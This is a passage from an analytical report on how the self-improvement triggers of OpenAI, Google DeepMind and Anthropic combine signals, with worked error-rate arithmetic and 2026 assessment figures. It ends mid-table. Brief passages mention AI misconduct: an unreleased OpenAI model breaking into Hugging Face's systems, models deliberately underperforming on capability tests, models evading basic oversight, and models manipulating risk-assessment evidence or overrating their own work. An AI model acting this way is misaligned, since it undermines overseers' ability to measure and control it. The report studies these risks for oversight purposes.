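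In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI said on August 18 it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI had determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

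The Astra case is the best evidence of what OpenAI does at a Critical level. OpenAI restricted work on Astra to research environments with higher security after concluding that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, which is a much lower bar than proving them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the training workloads it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total chip use in these workloads fell by only about 2%. Shifting chips to other models may be acceptable if the danger is one model's hacking skills. But self-acceleration involves the whole research programme, so halting one model would achieve little if others took over its chips and research.

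### Google DeepMind's two research levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two "critical capability levels" for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. The automation level is a leading signal, but the acceleration level is a lagging one because the speed-up must already have happened.

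OpenAI treats its two indicators as alternative signs of a single level. Google gives each of its levels a separate response, based on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that describes how well a company protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration and security level 4 for automation. Recommending at least security level 3 is an any-of rule because either research level is enough to trigger it, while only automation triggers security level 4.

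Both of Google's responses are milder than OpenAI's halt. Before releasing a model at either level, or using it for high-risk internal work such as automating AI research, Google must document an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can keep developing the model without that argument as long as it judges security adequate. A false alarm would therefore disrupt Google's work much less than OpenAI's, so Google could set a lower threshold. It's hard to tell whether it has, because Google doesn't quantify "substantially".

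Google DeepMind's baseline is also vague. "Historical rates" could mean any period, including last year, whereas OpenAI compares the current pace with a fixed year, 2024. If progress sped up by 30% every year and assessors always compared it with the year before, they would never see more than a 1.3-fold increase, even though after five years the pace would be 3.7 times what it was at the start.

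The automation level has a similar problem, because the word "any" can be read two ways. The natural reading is that the model could automate whichever team one picks, which makes the level an all-of rule that triggers only once the last team can be automated. A looser reading is that automating one team is enough, which makes it an any-of rule. If there are ten teams and a model has a 90% chance of being able to replace each one, independently of the others, it is almost certain to meet the looser reading but has only a 35% chance of meeting the stricter one.

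Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on April 17, 2026. The previous version, from September 2025, had separate levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Version 3.1 merges research and misalignment into one domain and adds "tracked capability levels" for lesser risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, lists the addition of these levels as one of the two main changes. The only tracked level in the merged domain covers stealth, where a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google added no lower level for research speed-up, so any early warning of that must come from the alert thresholds.

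### How an alert threshold works

Google assesses models at intervals, so a model could pass a critical level between two assessments. To prevent this, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. It can base the threshold on test results, expert opinion and other evidence. For the research levels, it may also use data on its own progress, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

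When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The alert threshold can be looser than the critical level because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary assessment.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover the progress made before anyone can act. Suppose a company measures capability by the length of task a model can complete, and that this length doubles every d months. If L is the critical level, T is the time between assessments and R is the time needed to put safeguards in place, the alert threshold should be no higher than

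L × 2^(−(T + R)/d)

Suppose the critical level is a task length of 160 hours, assessments are four months apart and a response takes two months. The alert threshold should then be 80 hours if the task length doubles every six months, 40 hours if it doubles every three, and 20 hours if it doubles every two. Self-acceleration shortens the doubling time, so a fixed alert threshold fails in the situation it is meant to catch. Google allows for this and may assess more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level too small.

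The gap should be even wider because of measurement error. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over twenty, so a twofold gap would be smaller than the uncertainty in a single estimate.

Google can also raise an alert threshold after a model has set off the alert, without any outside party's agreement. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, its plan may be to update the threshold. This is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but a safer rule would let Google raise the threshold only for future models and require it to publish the old value, the new value and the reason.

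### Why join a leading indicator to a lagging one

The two indicators fail in different ways, and an any-of rule uses each to cover for the other's misses.

The main advantage of a capability test is that it can fire before any harm is done. But it misses cases in which research speeds up without any single impressive agent. Thousands of mediocre agents, each doing a small part of the work under human direction, might double the pace of research while every one of them fails a test for a superhuman scientist. A trigger based on an observed speed-up would detect this, whatever the cause. It would also work if a model deliberately underperformed on the capability test.

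The observed speed-up misses AI that is ready to take over research but hasn't yet, perhaps because the company is short of chips or has restricted the AI's use. Someone who stole the model might not face those limits. Google similarly recommends its strongest security for the automation level because anyone with the model and enough computing power could quickly reach much greater capabilities.

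An any-of rule triggers as soon as either condition is met, so it is the natural choice when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. OpenAI's other Critical levels, biological and cyber, also each consist of two conditions joined by "or".

This advantage depends on the leading indicator working. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI has not defined "superhuman research-scientist". AI systems already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, so the term needs a criterion that distinguishes skill at those tasks from skill at research as a whole. Without one, the Safety Advisory Group could always decide that a model falls short, which would leave OpenAI with only the lagging indicator.

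### What "sustainably for several months" does

OpenAI's lagging indicator also contains an all-of rule, which applies across months. The pace must be high for "several" months in a row.

A requirement of several months makes sense because, at one generation every four weeks, a single month gives only one observation, and one fast generation might be luck. Release dates are even less reliable. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026. Someone counting releases might conclude that Google was producing a generation every nine days, but these were variants in one family that make different trade-offs between speed and depth. The requirement would stop such a burst from firing the trigger.

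Requiring several consecutive high readings delays the trigger. Suppose an assessor measures the pace once a month, with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and that errors in different months are independent. The table compares a trigger that fires on one high reading with triggers that need three or six in a row.

| High readings needed | Average wait once self-acceleration starts | Average time between false alarms |
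|---|---|---|
| One | 1.25 months | 10 months |
| Three in a row | 4.8 months | 93 years |
| Six in a row | 14 months | More than 90,000 years |

At five times the 2024 pace, 4.8 months bring two years' worth of 2024 progress, and 14 months bring nearly six. The six-month version takes so long to fire because one mistaken low reading restarts the count. A k-of-n rule across months avoids this. A trigger that needs four high readings out of the last six has a 90% chance of firing within six months of the start, compared with 26% for six in a row. Its false alarm rate is still only about 1 in 800 for any given six-month window. "Four months out of six" would therefore be a better and more precise rule than "several months".

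Waiting also removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because errors in this signal tend to persist. If a company doubles its stock of chips, the pace could rise in every following month without any help from AI agents. Suppose a false high reading has a 70% chance of being followed by another the next month. The probability of three in a row is then 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 5%, which is half the 10% false alarm rate of a single reading. Waiting more months can't correct a mistake about the cause. OpenAI requires that the model be "causing" the improvement, so an assessor would have to separate AI's contribution from that of the new chips.

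### OpenAI's figures for September 2026

OpenAI published its data on September 6, 2026, and announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It uses this term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

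The most quoted figure is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. In Fortune, Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day. But it measures running time, not output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full agent-workday.

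The speed-up that 3.1 agent-workdays could produce depends on how much an hour of agent work is worth. The next table uses the square-root rule again, along with the assumption that algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress.

| Value of an agent hour compared with a human hour | Total research labour | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
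| One tenth | 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.07 times |
| Half | 2.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Equal | 4.1 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |

Even if agents were as good as OpenAI's researchers hour for hour, overall progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, and a fivefold speed-up would take about 80. The model behind these estimates is crude, and it overstates how hard OpenAI's threshold is to reach, because growth in compute since 2024 also shortens the time between generations. Still, by these estimates the company is a long way from its Critical level, and the agent-workday ratio could grow many times over before the lagging indicator was met.

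The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agents rose at the same time, but that its available compute also grew significantly. More chips allow more experiments whether or not agents set them up, so the record high can't show how much agents contributed.

The most useful figure is how often agents needed help. Over the six months OpenAI analysed, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of these tasks alone, however high their overall success rate was. If they succeeded at 80% of the tasks, they completed less than 40% unaided. The average covers January to July, so the unaided share for July alone could be higher. High-level planning made up a minimal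 share of what agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

The median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The 3.1 average may therefore describe a minority of heavy users better than it does a typical researcher. OpenAI defines the High level by an effect equal to giving an assistant to "every" researcher, but a large gain for a few people could meet that definition on average while most researchers gained little.

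OpenAI judges that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that the overall pace probably won't rise as fast as these metrics do. It gives no estimate of the overall speed-up.

### Google DeepMind's figures for October 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, and assesses how far AI has automated Google's research. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. The forecasting service FutureSearch notes that Argon's model card lists both research levels as not reached. FutureSearch says Google is well short of its alert thresholds and estimates a chance of about 31% that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

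According to the Chinese news report *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (凤凰网, 2026), AI agents now write most production code and fix bugs, but a person must review each change before it goes in.

On this evidence, the share of code that AI writes is a poor signal. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by…* reports that the share across all of Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. A trigger set at 50% would have fired in autumn 2025, but about a year later Google found no significant acceleration. Writing code is only one step of the work, and experiments and reviews still take time.

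Google's leaders have since described the situation differently. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He also credited it with the faster release schedule, but did not claim that the loop runs without people. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said in October that the company was starting on this loop.

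The October finding and Kavukcuoglu's remark can both be true. AI could be a major factor in progress while the pace holds steady, if the pace would otherwise have dropped. Google's acceleration level, which compares today's pace with past rates, would miss this case. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, since Google released three more models after Argon. But a faster release schedule is close to what the acceleration level describes. If Kavukcuoglu's account is right, Google should reassess that level and publish the result, because an interview gives outsiders no figures to check.

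### Which rules would have fired

These figures are enough to test the simple rules, though some signals need substitutes. Neither company has published its agent compute share. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents control part of the compute used to develop Gemini, but gives no number. The ratio of hours agents run to hours people work can substitute for this share.

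The outcome depends on the thresholds, so the next table uses a loose and a strict version of the capability and speed-up signals.

| Signal and threshold | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, loose: AI can do a defined kind of research or coding work with human help | Passes (research intern) | Passes (most production code) |
| Capability, strict: AI does more than half of such work without human intervention or review | Falls short (under half of 4–8 hour tasks) | Falls short (people review every code change) |
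| Speed-up, loose: a measure of research activity is above its earlier record | Passes (experiments per experimenter) | No figure |
| Speed-up, strict: AI has at least doubled the overall pace | No figure | Falls short (no significant acceleration) |
| Agent use: agents run for more hours than people work | Passes (3.1) | No figure |

Combining the signals gives these results, with the same agent-use threshold in both versions:

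| Rule | OpenAI, loose | OpenAI, strict | Google DeepMind, loose | Google DeepMind, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | Fires | Fires | Fires | Depends on agent use |
| Two-of-three | Fires | Depends on speed-up | Fires if speed-up or agent use passes | Does not fire |
| All-of | Fires | Does not fire | Fires if speed-up and agent use both pass | Does not fire |

Even the all-of rule fires for OpenAI if the thresholds are loose, but it fires for neither company if they are strict. As in the bell-curve example, the thresholds matter more here than the choice between "any" and "all".

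The loose speed-up threshold is the least defensible. OpenAI's record number of experiments passes it, but OpenAI points out that its compute had grown too. Adding "because of AI" to the threshold would make it unclear whether the record still passes, and would leave the decision to whoever judges the cause, currently the company itself.

In four of the twelve cases, the outcome depends on missing numbers. Google could count its agents' hours and its experiments, as OpenAI has done, so a regulator could count the agent-use signal or the loose speed-up signal as fired if its figure is missing. But OpenAI may have no reliable estimate to disclose for the strict speed-up signal. Counting that signal as fired would make the two-of-three rule fire on agent hours and missing evidence. An outside assessment would be better, and the regulator could count the signal as fired only if the company refused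 to cooperate.

These figures would not trigger either company's rule. At OpenAI, people still set the research agenda and step in during most of the longer tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a superhuman research scientist, and the data give no sign of a fivefold pace. Google found that Argon had reached neither of the company's levels. These thresholds seem right for a trigger that halts development, but they would be too strict for one that only requires more reporting, because agents' work rose from less than one workday per human workday to 3.1 within about three months.

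### What an any-of rule requires of its weakest signal

An any-of rule has a false alarm rate at least as high as the highest among its signals. Suppose an observed speed-up has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Adding an independent capability test with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30% gives a trigger with a hit rate of 96% and a false alarm rate of 31%. If the prior probability of self-acceleration is 5%, only 14% of the trigger's alarms are correct. Replacing the test with a stricter one that has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2% lowers the trigger's hit rate to 84% and its false alarm rate to 3%, and 60% of its alarms are then correct.

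A designer can check each signal by asking whether it would justify the action if it were the only signal to fire. Agent hours would justify a reporting duty, since a report takes little effort and a jump to 3.1 is worth explaining. They would not justify a halt, because long agent run times alone are not a good reason to stop a research programme. The share of code that AI writes would not justify anything more than a report. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would justify even a halt, provided that the assessor has correctly identified its cause.

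An any-of rule tolerates misses much better. A signal that rarely fires does no harm if another catches the same cases in time, so a vague signal is easy to overlook. If no model ever counts as a "superhuman research-scientist", that indicator will never cause a false alarm, and the rule will still appear to have two ways of firing. With the rates above, the rule's true hit rate would be 0.6 instead of 0.84, and every alarm would come after months of very fast progress. To make the leading indicator work, OpenAI would have to name the research tasks, the people the agent must outperform and the share of tasks on which it must do so.

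It would also help if outsiders could check at least one of the signals. Under an any-of rule, one independent signal is enough to fire the trigger, even if the company controls all the others. Both of OpenAI's indicators depend mainly on evidence from inside the company. Outside bodies tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found no outside evaluator for self-improvement. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants frameworks like this one to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

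## Anthropic: full substitution, or a doubled pace with a plausible cause

OpenAI and Google both require that AI be the cause of a faster pace, but neither gives a standard of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, sets one by requiring only that AI be a plausible cause. Its threshold for automated research is therefore a good test of what happens when attribution becomes a separate condition.

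### The threshold as a formula

Under version 3.1, the trigger fires if

S or (D and P and G)

where the letters stand for these conditions:

- S (substitution): Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of 5.
- D (doubling): Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
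- P (plausible cause): it is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity.
- G (growth): if the trend continued, it could lead to even greater acceleration.

S is a capability signal and D is a research speed-up. The rule does not use agent compute share. S is very strict because it covers the entire research staff. One senior researcher whose judgment no model can match would keep S false, even if models could do everyone else's job. The conditions joined by "and" are therefore likely to set off the trigger before S does.

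The word "expect" in D lets the trigger fire earlier. Research speed-up is a lagging signal, so a rule that waited for an observed doubling would always fire late. But the policy gives no time horizon, so a company that expects its pace to double in five years could satisfy D today. A company that would rather not fire the trigger could also decide that its forecasts are still too uncertain.

### From a 9-fold year to an 81-fold year

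A footnote to the policy gives a worked example of "double the rate of progress". Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much compute as the year before and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold "effective scaleup", as if the developer had used 9 times the compute with the old algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold effective scaleup (9 × 9).

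An 18-fold year would fall far short. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by B and the year in question multiplies it by X, the pace is

log X / log B

times normal. For an 18-fold year this is log 18 / log 9, or about 1.3.

If compute keeps tripling, an 81-fold year requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. By Cotra's square-root rule, that takes nine times the research labour. An 81-fold year could also come from 27 times the compute and an ordinary year of algorithmic progress, with no help from AI. Condition P is meant to exclude that case.

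### How the wording changed

Version 3.0, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and that version 3.1 specifies the rate of progress. As with OpenAI's High level, doubling research labour raises the overall pace only to about 1.2 times normal. In the footnote's example, that gives a 14-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold if the pace itself doubles.

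Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from a fixed period in the past to the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 of July 8, 2026, requires the pace to be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. It also tightens G by requiring that further acceleration seem likely, not just possible.

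The table applies both versions to four invented cases, in which a normal year is 9-fold.

| What happens | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles researchers' productivity and the year is 14-fold | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| The year is 9-fold but would have been 3-fold without AI | Could fire | Does not fire |
| AI makes the year 81-fold | Fires if more acceleration is possible | Fires if more acceleration is likely |
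| New chips alone make the year 81-fold | Does not fire | Does not fire |

Anthropic made the change because of the second case. It argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the pace may well stay steady. That aim is reasonable, but the trigger, like Google's acceleration level, now misses self-acceleration that a slowdown hides. The slowdown might also end suddenly. If a chip shortage had caused it, the pace could double as soon as the chips arrived, with no earlier warning from the trigger.

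The revision took effect a week before July 15, the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk report. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, who discusses that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new wording harder to parse but fine. Mowshowitz objects more to the general practice of changing rules, and wants a much higher bar for doing so when a company may be about to cross one. Adding a condition with "and" can only make a trigger fire less often, so a company that does this near the threshold should publish the results of applying both versions to its current figures.

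### What the attribution condition does

A doubled pace alone would be a poor trigger for a company that is buying chips quickly. An invented example shows how much P helps. Suppose the prior is 5%, as before, and D has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, with new chips causing most of the false alarms. When AI did cause the doubling, assessors find that explanation plausible 95% of the time and can prove it 50% of the time. When AI did not cause it, they still find the explanation plausible 40% of the time and wrongly think they have proved it 5% of the time.

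| Condition on the cause | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 17% |
| AI is a plausible cause | 0.76 | 0.08 | 33% |
| AI is the proven cause | 0.40 | 0.01 | 68% |

Requiring a plausible cause removes more than half of the false alarms and loses few real cases. It is better than requiring proof if a miss is more than about 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than having no causal condition unless a miss is more than 57 times as bad. Anthropic's choice is therefore good over a wide range of these ratios, provided that assessors apply the word "plausible" as written.

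The rule is harder to apply as written than it sounds, because the policy gives no figure for how likely a cause must be to count as plausible. To hold back a trigger on the grounds of attribution, Anthropic has to find it implausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and thinking that other causes are more likely isn't enough. If assessors are 80% confident that chips were responsible, there is still a 20% chance that AI was, and many people would call that plausible.

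The low standard also applies only to the cause. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling itself, so it can consider a doubled pace plausible and still report that the trigger has not fired.

The baselines also depend on judgments about causes. New chips raise the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, so comparing the pace with that rate should already filter out their effect, and P then requires the same judgment again. A fast period counts towards the past record only if AI did not contribute significantly. Suppose a company's progress rises from 9-fold to 27-fold a year, which is 1.5 times the old pace, and stays there for three model generations. If the company wrongly decides that AI had little to do with it, the 27-fold pace becomes the record, and doubling it requires 729-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold, which can keep the trigger from firing for years.

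### Opus 4.6: saturated tests and 16 members of staff

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold then in force, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it also wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

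The February risk report relied on the same claim. It argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research of any kind was very low because the model could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Anthropic's claim therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

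A saturated test gives the same result whether or not a model is near the threshold. Its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 1, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. The three signals from earlier each have a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. If one of them saturates, a two-of-three rule fires whenever either of the others does, so its false alarm rate rises from 0.028 to 0.19. An all-of rule then depends on the two remaining signals, with a hit rate of 0.64 and a false alarm rate of 0.01. If a second signal saturates, the two-of-three rule always fires and the all-of rule depends on the one remaining signal.

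Anthropic's case resembled the all-of rule. The model had passed the tests, so the staff survey decided the outcome. The tests had also lost their main strength, the evidence that a failure provides, because they were saturated and models no longer failed them.

Sixteen answers are a weak replacement. Even if all 16 people had said that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, up to 17% of the staff could have thought otherwise (the 95% upper limit for a random sample). Changing one answer shifts the result by 6 percentage points. The respondents work at the same company and use the same models in similar ways, so their errors are probably correlated. They also have a stake in the answer.

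METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding. It identified flaws in the survey, including a missing answer that Anthropic had miscounted. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as early results from a test called MirrorCode and impressions of the model in public use. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. Because an outside reviewer can reject the evidence for a finding and still accept the finding, a trigger needs a rule for that case. The simplest rule would be to leave the result as "undetermined" until the company supplies better evidence.

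The argument also failed to rule out D. If a model cannot replace a junior researcher, it cannot replace the whole staff, so S is false, but mediocre agents can still speed up research.

Anthropic had partly prepared for an unreliable finding. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. For this one requirement, Anthropic treated an uncertain signal as if it had fired, which is sensible when the response is not burdensome.

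### Mythos Preview: above trend, but for other reasons

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the outcome depended on whether AI had caused a jump in capability. Anthropic tracks its progress with a capability index, a single number derived from many test scores. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, the Opus models stayed on the trend set by earlier progress, while Mythos was several months ahead of it. Anthropic believes that AI did not cause this jump, so in its view P was false.

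One model is not enough evidence to fire a trigger, because a single unusually large training run could put it months ahead of the trend even if the pace of research had not changed. But outsiders could not check the explanation, because the evidence of what caused the jump is inside Anthropic.

Anthropic has since described the cause in more detail. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that factors other than AI had caused a speed-up in 2025. Anthropic also believed that its AI models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster trend going. Version 3.4 has no clear rule for a speed-up that other factors start and AI helps sustain. The sustained pace counts as AI's work when compared with the rate expected without AI, but it may not count at all when compared with the record, because the 2025 pace could itself be the record.

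### Mythos 5 and the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's evidence on later models included examples of them falling short of people. In May, for instance, Anthropic listed cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 made things up or ignored corrections. Such examples are useful evidence against S, but they can't show how often the failures happen or how much they slow research.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR considered it likely that Mythos 5 could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that its abilities were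 roughly on trend. But METR's tasks, like Anthropic's own, were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's clearest tests were by then saturated. One replacement is CoBench, a set of problems from Anthropic's own work that its staff have since solved. A model's score is the share of problems whose root cause it finds. Anthropic leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, and thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff.

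| Model | CoBench score | Distance from 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 points |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 points |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 22.2 points |

CoBench is a better signal than a saturated test because scores on it can still rise and it uses real research problems. But the newer Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so either the test is noisy or a generally stronger model can be worse at this work. The 85% mark is a judgment, and CoBench only tests finding the cause of a known problem, which doesn't require choosing which problems are worth working on. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month of progress, but 12.5 points above Mythos 5 on CoBench, so a model can be especially good at research without standing out on a general index.

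The evidence on the pace was much closer to the threshold. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

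If growth in a normal year is 9-fold, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold year, and the threshold is 81. No existing method can measure the pace that finely. A finding of "not crossed" at 1.97 is therefore almost no evidence of which side of the threshold the company is on. The finding also depends on the standard of proof for D. If the policy required only a plausible doubling, as it requires only a plausible cause, the trigger would have fired in August.

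METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. Readers who saw "less than a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3, so a company should publish its estimate and range along with the verdict.

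Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. It regards a doubled pace as a possible early warning. The danger it has in mind is progress that feeds on itself and yields an effective scale-up of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If a normal year brings a 9-fold scale-up, that is about 3.1 to 10.5 times the normal pace. At the low end, the gap between the warning at 2 and the danger at 3.1 is small, and an error as large as the one between 1.3 and 2 would cover most of it.

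### How much faster researchers would have to work

Anthropic also publishes figures on how much its staff get done, but these are harder to relate to the threshold. According to Anthropic, its engineers merge about 8 times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, according to vibecodehq's summary of the same paper. In a March poll of 130 staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Anthropic's most capable AI. In September 2026, Favaro and Wright of Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

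How close these gains are to the threshold depends on how much faster researchers must work for progress to double. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates about fivefold, near the low end of Cotra's range of four to nine. Anthropic's findings imply that it either thinks a larger speedup is needed or strongly doubts its own poll, because it still put the acceleration below twofold after its staff reported a fourfold gain.

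The next table treats each figure as if it were a true gain in research labour and assumes that algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress. The middle column uses the square-root rule, and the last column gives labour more weight.

| Reported figure, taken as a gain in labour | Pace if a doubling takes 9 times the labour | Pace if it takes 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times the code | 1.9 | 2.6 |
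| 4 times the output | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 26% of work led by Claude (1.35 times) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The factor of 1.35 in the last row assumes that people spend no time on the work Claude leads and get no help with the rest. It leaves out the time they spend supervising Claude, but also the help Claude gives in a supporting role.

No figure in the middle column reaches 2. In the last column, the code figure is well above 2 and the staff poll is close to it. Redwood's estimate would therefore not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in the spring, but it would make a confident denial hard to defend.

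The figures are weak evidence of a gain in labour. Engineers can produce more code without producing more research, and an engineer with an AI assistant may merge long programs where short ones would do. The poll measures what people believe about their own output. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers took longer with AI tools, which is a reason for caution about the size of the gain, although the tools have improved a great deal since.

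Anthropic's models rated the work behind the 26% figure, which could bias it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and says that assessors should then consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence. A model might also simply overrate its own contribution. Having people rate a sample of the same work without knowing the model's ratings would show how large the error is. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more informative than the 26% figure itself, because a constant bias could not explain the rise.

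### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and the finding that the threshold was met

When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, it relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research capability (METR, 2026). METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Nearly all of the signals in the assessment came from Anthropic, so the 212 benchmark scores don't amount to hundreds of independent signals.

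METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 performed substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its results in the language-model competition. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In its November 9 system card, Anthropic likewise judged that the model was not close to replacing the research staff and had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

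A day later, Anthropic reported in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the two documents are compatible, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. In the formula, S was false, and D became true because of the word "expect".

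The filings show how quickly the assessment changed:

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
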